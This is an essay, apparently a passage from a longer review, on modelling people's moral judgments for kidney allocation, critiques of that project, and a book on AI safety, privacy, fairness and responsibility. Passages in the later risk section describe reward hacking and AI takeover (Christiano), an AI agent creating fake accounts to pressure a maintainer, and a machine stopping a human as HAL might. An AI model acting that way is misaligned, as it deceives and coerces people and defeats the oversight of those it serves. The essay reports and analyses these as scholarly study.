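| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, after starting with more complex rules |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their weights |

Models trained on these answers predicted the last group worst, with error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher than for people who were stable on both measures. The gap was largest for small neural networks trained on one person at a time and smallest for GPT-2, an old language model that the researchers trained on everyone's answers together. However, GPT-2 made more errors than the individual models in every group.

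Some of this error is unavoidable. If a person chooses A 80% of the time and nothing explains the exceptions, a model can do no better than to predict A every time, and it will be wrong 20% of the time. But for people who were unstable on both measures, models trained on a single session also tended to predict less accurately as time passed. This happened for three of the four sessions used for training, which suggests that some of these people were changing how they decided.

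### A change of mind or noise

Two people could each choose patient A five times and patient B five times, one switching unpredictably and the other choosing A in the early sessions and B in all the later ones. Both would have a stability of 0.5, but they call for different corrections. A program should average over many of the first person's answers, and perhaps conclude that the two patients are tied. Averaging the second person's answers would produce a view that the person has never held, so it may be better to discard the early ones.

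Many of the 404 participants came to rely on fewer features over time, and Keswani and colleagues give two explanations. People may have worked out what they cared about, in which case a program should follow their later answers. Or they may have grown tired and looked only at the feature that mattered most to them, in which case their earlier answers were more careful. The choices would look the same either way, so their order does not show which answers to trust. The researchers conclude that they need to ask people for their reasons.

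People's stated reasons can also be unreliable. People with the most stable answers relied on few features but reported that more had influenced them. They may have misunderstood their own decisions, or they may have been describing how they thought they ought to decide, which is closer to what Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to know.

The problem also affects which questions to ask. The 2021 paper recommends asking about the conflicts that reveal most about how a person weighs features. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested this strategy on simulated people whose values the researchers programmed to change. With few features, the better of two methods for picking questions recovered well after the change. With many features and a drastic change, both methods did no better than random questions, and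 sometimes worse, because they had chosen their questions to suit the old values.

Instability need not be an error. Boerstler and colleagues note that someone who is indifferent between two patients can pick a different one each time and still be following a consistent policy. The choice still matters to the patients, however, and a hospital would need to know that it was dealing with a tie.

All this makes it hard for the surgeon to interpret a disagreement with the program. He may be tired, he may have changed his mind since he trained it, or the case may be close enough that he would waver even when rested. The sensible response depends on which of these is true. Neither of the repeated-question studies tested the 2021 corrections, since everyone saw the same facts about the patients each time. No one has yet shown that people's corrected judgments are steadier than their original ones.

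### Objections and replies

A steady judgment can still be wrong. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, discuss Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg and compare moral judgment with face recognition. A system that has learned from clear photographs may recognise the same people in blurred ones, and engineers can check this with photographs of people they already know. They have no such check for a contested moral question. If a society glorifies youth, its members may wrongly favour the young, and a program that learned from them would repeat the mistake. The example is relevant to the kidney work because most people in the 2020 survey wanted age to count.

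Schuster and Kilov treat the proposal as mainly political because Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they don't aim to tell people "what is really and truly moral or immoral". This reading is too lenient, because Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also offer idealized judgment as evidence of what is right. They argue that an ideal observer "should know what is morally wrong if anyone does". That is plausible for a perfect observer, but the program would remove only some errors from ordinary people's judgments. The 2021 paper gives no way to tell how close the corrected judgments come to those of an ideal observer.

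It is also unclear whose judgments should count. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the public has some right to see its values reflected in hospitals it pays for, but they don't settle how to combine models of individuals into a model of the group. This is harder because people's choices are unstable. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' contested pairs, people chose the first patient 52.9% of the time, while the average person departed from their own usual choice about 14% of the time, so a second survey might not find the same majority.

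Schuster and Kilov argue that such a survey would lack democratic authority anyway. They imagine a public divided over whether past substance abuse should affect a patient's place on an organ waiting list. In a referendum, people could debate the policy and would know what they were voting for. People who judge pairs of patients don't know what policy a machine will learn from their answers, or how much their answers will affect it.

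This objection is strongest against systems that nobody can interpret. The hybrid approach can produce a list of features and weights, which a hospital could publish and submit to debate or a vote. That step would answer much of the objection, though the 2021 paper does not include it. The objection is also weaker against a private adviser trained on one surgeon's judgments, although the surgeon's values have no democratic authority either.

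Other critics think preferences are the wrong thing to model. Keswani and colleagues report that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, 2024) argues that values change, depend on context and do not easily reduce to a number. The instability results support at least the claim that values change. The group usually replies that its "moral preferences" are judgments about how to treat other people, not tastes or self-interest. That answers the objection that machines should not serve selfish wishes, but not the objection that values do not easily reduce to a number.

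In *Preferences as fairness judgments*, Rogowski and John (2024) examine an idea in health economics that closely resembles idealized judgment. The economist John Harsanyi proposed that policy should satisfy the preferences people would have if they were well informed, had thought carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. Rogowski and John object that somebody must make difficult value judgments about what to remove from people's actual preferences, and that nobody knows how to measure the hypothetical preferences that remain. They would have representatives of the affected groups work out values by deliberation, then use surveys to check those values.

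Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg partly answer the first point by removing only what people themselves regard as errors. This works for race, but not for a criminal record or number of dependants, which some people consider relevant and others do not. They also count "excessive emotion" as an error without saying how much is too much. A surgeon who feels for a patient's small children may be biased, or may be noticing something that matters. Their experiments are a start on measurement, but they can only show how people react to a particular set of facts.

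In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, the philosopher Jacob Sparks objects to relying on prediction at all. He argues that a machine trained to predict human moral judgments does not make any itself, because it cannot reflect on whether its goal is good. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg can accept this, since they say the AI need not endorse or even understand the judgments it predicts. Sparks also worries that such machines risk "calcifying moral thought" at one time and place, which is harder to dismiss. New surveys would help, but researchers would again struggle to tell moral progress from noise, this time across a whole society.

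Finally, people who rely on a moral adviser may lose the ability to do without it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg attribute this worry to Stephen Cave and colleagues (2019), who also feared that people would not notice the adviser's mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that the dangers are "overblown", can be minimized, and matter less than the benefits, but they give no evidence. Their comparison of the program to GPS does not help, since drivers who follow GPS often fail to learn the route.

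Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, warns that handing moral judgment to AI could weaken critical thinking and shift responsibility away from people. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, recommend AI advisers that inspire people to act morally over ones that merely tell them what to do. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's design offers some protection, because the surgeon judges first and can see which features led to the prediction. But a surgeon with only a few minutes to decide has little time to examine those features and may simply do what the program suggests.

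## Safety, privacy, fairness and responsibility when such systems are used

A hospital that let its surgeons consult a program that predicts their corrected judgments would still need to know how the program can fail, what happens to patients' data, whether some groups are disadvantaged, and who is responsible for a bad decision. Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2024) discuss these questions for AI in general in *Moral AI And How We Get There*. After an opening chapter on what AI is, they give a chapter each to safety, privacy, fairness and responsibility. The sixth chapter presents their own work on building human morality into AI, and the seventh discusses what people can do.

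The introduction describes both benefits and harms of AI. Steve Mahan, who is blind, gets around Santa Clara in an autonomous car, sometimes alone. Joshua Brown died in 2016 when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, could not distinguish a white truck from the bright sky. AI helps park rangers catch poachers, but the Chinese government also uses facial recognition to track the Uighurs, a largely Muslim minority. Schaich Borg and her co-authors conclude that AI deserves "both pessimism and optimism". They think people who address the moral issues thoughtfully can typically build and use it safely.

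They define AI broadly, as any machine-based system that reliably makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans have set. The definition covers a kidney-matching algorithm as well as a chatbot. They add that most of their proposals don't depend on how intelligent a system is. That claim is reasonable for privacy or bias, but less so for loss of control, where the danger depends largely on what the system can do.

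### Present dangers and runaway AI

The chapter on safety includes Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" and the reply of the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In a 2025 review, the Portuguese journalist Maria João Guimarães describes how the book handles the standard example of an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and destroys the world to do it. Schaich Borg and colleagues consider such a disaster neither inevitable nor a mere exaggeration, and they want people to start planning how to contain a runaway system. This is difficult because people struggle to teach a machine the common sense they take for granted when they give instructions, and to foresee what mistakes the machine will make.

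Most of the chapter is about AI that already exists. In "safety-critical" uses such as transport, defence and medicine, a failure can kill people. The introduction describes an anti-aircraft gun in Lohatlha, South Africa, that went out of control under AI direction and fired hundreds of shells, killing nine people and wounding 14. Social media is not usually classed as safety-critical, but the authors think it can do great harm too. Its algorithms can cause harm without malfunctioning, because they choose posts that keep people on the platform, and these are often posts that provoke anger at other groups. In India in 2017, false rumours spread online about people who stole children's organs, and the book links them to the beating of more than 150 innocent people.

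People also cause harm by trusting AI too much, or by losing practice at tasks they hand over to it. This is a problem for one of Sinnott-Armstrong's own suggestions. In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, he imagined a hospital committee with ten cases to decide in an hour. Its members could settle on answers beforehand, compare them with the computer's, and spend the hour on the two cases where they differ. But if the committee and the computer make the same mistake, nobody will discuss that case. Shared mistakes are likely because the computer learned from the committee's earlier decisions.

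Sinnott-Armstrong and his two co-authors do not expect AI development to slow down. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a programme at the University of Texas that recommends their book, they point to scientists' love of discovery, companies' desire for profits, and the rivalry between the United States and China. If they are right, the people who would have to plan for containment are also the ones racing to develop AI. Ethics Unwrapped finds the three "slightly more sanguine" about apocalyptic dangers than its own writers are.

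### Sinnott-Armstrong on AI risk since 2016

Sinnott-Armstrong used to put more emphasis on preventing catastrophe. In a talk at Duke in October 2016, he said the aim was AI that "mimics human morality to avoid doomsdays" and improves our understanding of moral thinking, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong discusses artificial intelligence and morality*. He also argued that the United States should outlaw self-driving cars that favour the driver over pedestrians.

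Conitzer had described the same project quite differently a few days or weeks earlier. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, reports Conitzer's view that rogue AI was not a viable threat and would not be one for a long time. On this account, the team wanted ordinary systems to handle the moral choices people face every day. Conitzer thought human-like AI was "still quite far away", perhaps decades, but considered it sensible to start thinking about rules for it.

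In an undated Oxford video, introduced in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Video Series*, Sinnott-Armstrong was asked about the worries that moral AI might make people morally lazy, that someone might abuse it, and that it might take over the world. He discussed the last worry at length in the Templeton interview. The transcript is also undated, but the project he discusses ran from 2018 to 2020.

The interviewer asked Sinnott-Armstrong whether he was building a HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns against its crew. He said no, arguing that somebody has to tell a program what counts as winning at Go before it can learn a strategy, and that a chess program that aims to checkmate its opponent will not suddenly try to checkmate itself. A program meant to mimic human morality is similarly unlikely to invent its own. If it did, researchers could find out by surveying people again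 and comparing their answers with the machine's. He accepted that the wrong goal would be disastrous. He expected practical use to be decades away for weapons and cars, but sooner for kidney allocation.

Sinnott-Armstrong was less clear about who makes the final decision. In the kidney case, he insisted that a human decides. But if Dave, the astronaut who opposes HAL, were acting for himself and against everyone else, then "maybe we want HAL to stop him". A machine that can stop people does more than advise, so it requires a much better guarantee that its morality is right.

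Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is far more pessimistic and considers an AI takeover a serious risk. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

The disagreement is about whether a trained system ends up with the goal its makers intended. In chess it more or less does, because the rules define checkmate completely. No such definition exists for good moral judgment, so developers have to reward a stand-in, such as agreement with survey answers or approval from a grader. A system can learn to score well on the stand-in without adopting the intended goal. The group's kidney models raise little concern here, since they only fit weights to a handful of features and take no actions. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument is sound enough for these models but much weaker for AI agents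 that act on their own.

Suppose a company asks such an agent to get code accepted into a software project. The agent might create fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, even though it would correctly say, if asked, that most people think this is wrong. More surveys would not catch this problem, because they test only how well the agent predicts people's moral judgments, not whether it acts on them.

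Another reason Schaich Borg and colleagues are calm about the near future is that they see limits to what AI can do. Szczęch (2025), in *Sztuczna Inteligencja*, a review in a Polish journal of theology and morality, lists the weaknesses they describe, including a lack of common sense, an inability to learn from a few examples, and an inability to make plans with many steps. The claim about planning is out of date, because AI agents now carry out long software tasks that require many steps. Schaich Borg and colleagues did allow for such changes, as their book ends with the remark that AI is "just along for the ride—for now".

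### Privacy

DeepNude was an app that used AI to "undress" people in photographs. Sinnott-Armstrong and his co-authors use it to show how AI can violate a person's privacy and dignity. The example is slightly awkward because they mostly treat privacy as control over information about oneself. A fake nude contains no real information about the victim's body, so dignity explains the wrong better.

Other cases fit their definition well. Cameras with facial recognition can record who attends a protest or a religious service. One study in the book found that 19 of 21 smartphone apps sent data to a total of about 600 internet domains, some even when nobody was using them. AI also does indirect harm, because developers need so much data that other companies have a reason to collect and sell it to them.

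In 2012 the retailer Target sent coupons for baby items to a 16-year-old because its system had predicted from her purchases that she was pregnant. Her father complained to the store before she told him she was pregnant. She had never told Target about the pregnancy, so a rule that let her decide what to disclose would not have protected her.

Schaich Borg and colleagues find the two usual privacy protections inadequate. Companies ask users to consent to a privacy policy, but almost nobody reads these long, obscure documents, and someone who refuses may lose a service that has no alternative. Companies also remove names from their data, but anyone who can compare several databases can often restore them. For example, if a hospital releases kidney records with each patient's post code, date of birth and sex, and another list gives those three facts with people's names, matching the two will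 identify most of the patients.

Sinnott-Armstrong and his co-authors still think that AI development and privacy are compatible, and they describe efforts to reduce privacy violations. But privacy can conflict with fairness, for example when a hospital needs data on patients' race to test its program for bias.

### Fairness and bail scores

Courts in the United States use AI to help decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home. The system estimates how likely the person is to miss the trial or commit another crime. Sinnott-Armstrong and his coauthors distinguish three kinds of justice that using these estimates might violate. Distributive justice is about how benefits and burdens fall on different people, retributive justice is about whether punishment fits the crime, and procedural justice is about whether the process is fair.

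The distributive problem is bias. Training data may contain stereotypes or too few examples of some groups, and the authors mention black people, the poor, immigrants and women. The procedural problem is that defendants cannot challenge a score that nobody can explain to them. Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence partly because a program rated him a high risk to the community. The company that owned the program kept its workings secret. Szczęch complains that the authors raise the retributive question and then drop it.

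He also reports their point that nobody says which definition of fairness these systems use. To see why the definition matters, suppose a program rates 100 defendants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit another crime if released | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk | 40 | 16 |
| Rated high risk and would commit another crime | 30 | 12 |
| Rated high risk but would not | 10 | 4 |

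The program is fair by one measure, because a high-risk rating is correct 75% of the time in both groups (30 of 40 and 12 of 16). It also identifies 60% of future offenders in both. But its false positive rate, the share of harmless people it rates as high risk, is 20% in group A (10 of 50) and 5% in group B (4 of 80). A harmless person in group A is therefore four times as likely to end up in jail.

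Better programming cannot remove this conflict. When the groups' true rates of offending differ, no score can treat the groups equally on all three measures unless it makes no false accusations or catches nobody. Somebody has to make a moral choice about which kind of equality matters most. The problem is even harder in practice because courts have records of arrests, not of crimes, and the police may watch one group more closely than the other.

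The authors' main remedies are "interpretable" AI, which people can inspect to see how it reaches a decision, and work on removing bias. They argue that openness would also make doctors, patients and the public more willing to trust a system that ranks kidney patients. Guimarães notes an irony in this chapter, that unfair AI has drawn attention to how unfair human decisions already were. The authors think that AI could become fairer than people under the right conditions but has not yet done so.

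Sinnott-Armstrong was more confident in the Templeton interview, where he said a computer cannot be biased about race if nobody enters the patient's race. Another of his examples there counts against this. He imagined North Carolina giving people with criminal records lower priority for kidneys, then finding that this introduces racial bias because of who is in its prisons. He would let states try different policies and learn from each other over the years. This may work for legislation, but it does not help patients who miss out on a kidney in the meantime.

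### Who was responsible for Elaine Herzberg's death?

In 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Accountability* calls it the first recorded case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming *The Voice* on her phone.

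The AI expert Neil Lawrence explains that the car's software kept switching between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle and as "other" until two and a half seconds before the impact, when it settled on a bicycle. Bicycles usually travel along the road, so the car pulled to the right to go around her. But she was walking across the road, and the car drove into her. It began to brake only one second before it hit her. Lawrence observes that a confused human driver would have slowed down.

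Schaich Borg and colleagues use this death to examine responsibility gaps, harms for which nobody seems fully answerable. By responsibility they mean being open to sanctions, either moral ones such as shame and social exclusion or legal ones such as fines and prison. They consider the candidates in turn:

- Vasquez was not watching the road for several seconds before the crash, but it happened so fast that she might not have been able to react anyway.
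- Herzberg wore dark clothes, was under the influence of drugs and crossed where pedestrians were not supposed to.
- Uber's engineers had not allowed for people who cross in such places, and they made several other design errors.
- Uber as a company had low safety standards and ignored earlier problems.
- Arizona did not supervise safety standards, and it let Uber test there after California had forbidden it.
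- The AI cannot face legal sanctions at present, though the authors leave open whether moral ones might apply to some extent.

They do not say who was to blame. They warn that if nobody is, companies have less reason to make their systems safer, victims may go without compensation, and people can shift the blame onto the AI.

Herzberg's conduct does little to excuse the others, since people often cross roads in the wrong place and a car has to cope with that. Moral sanctions on the AI are hard to imagine, because a car does not suffer if people shun it. This leaves Vasquez, the engineers, Uber and Arizona, who all seem partly to blame, and with so many involved, each can blame another. The law can deal with some of this. As Ethics Unwrapped notes, some product liability rules make a seller pay for the harm its product does even if the seller was not careless. A family could receive compensation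 under such a rule before anyone settles who deserves punishment.

The case also bears on the kidney program, where Sinnott-Armstrong keeps a human in charge of the decision, so there is always somebody to hold responsible. Vasquez was in the car for the same reason. A person whose job is to overrule a machine that is usually right may stop paying attention, and then be blamed when a system that others designed fails.

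### The proposals and their reception

Schaich Borg and colleagues see a wide gap between companies' many ethical principles for AI and what the companies build. The principles are not law, and few developers have any training in moral decisions. Start-ups hurry to release something profitable under the motto "fail fast and fail often", then add to it instead of fixing its ethical problems. The engineers who build an application often receive a ready-made algorithm from people they never speak to, so they don't learn what its makers know about its weaknesses. There is also no accepted measure of a product's moral impact.

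Sinnott-Armstrong and his co-authors make five proposals. Companies should spread the use of tools for building moral AI, share what they learn about putting ethics into practice, and train their staff, including product managers, marketers and executives as well as engineers. Fourth, companies should consult the people whom a product may affect and explain to them how it works. The co-authors admit that this is a huge task, since a widely used product could affect almost anyone. Fifth, governments should regulate AI better. Governments often resist this because they think regulation slows innovation. Guimarães points out that President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which aimed to remove obstacles to American leadership in AI, went in the opposite direction.

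Guimarães and Ethics Unwrapped both praise the book as accessible to general readers. Guimarães adds that it has little on China and that the technology has advanced since it was published. Szczęch finds the writing clear but the treatment superficial. He finds the intended reader unclear because the early chapters explain the basics to beginners, while the last is for developers, who don't need the basics. He considers the sixth chapter the most important and regrets that it is the shortest, with only about 15 pages on how to put morality into AI. He also criticizes Sinnott-Armstrong and his co-authors for never saying which ethical theory they used to choose their basic values.

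One critic's deepest objection is that idealized judgment tacitly assumes there is one true ethics. In his view, giving a kidney to patient A is neither better nor worse than giving it to patient B, and either is far better than doing nothing. Sinnott-Armstrong makes the assumption openly, and told his Templeton interviewer that a single morality applies to all humans, although communities may reasonably differ over details such as what counts as an adequate excuse for causing a death. Most people seem to side with Sinnott-Armstrong about the two patients. In the group's coin-flip experiment, participants usually chose a patient even when they could have left the matter to chance. This suggests that most of them thought one choice was better, though it doesn't prove that it was.
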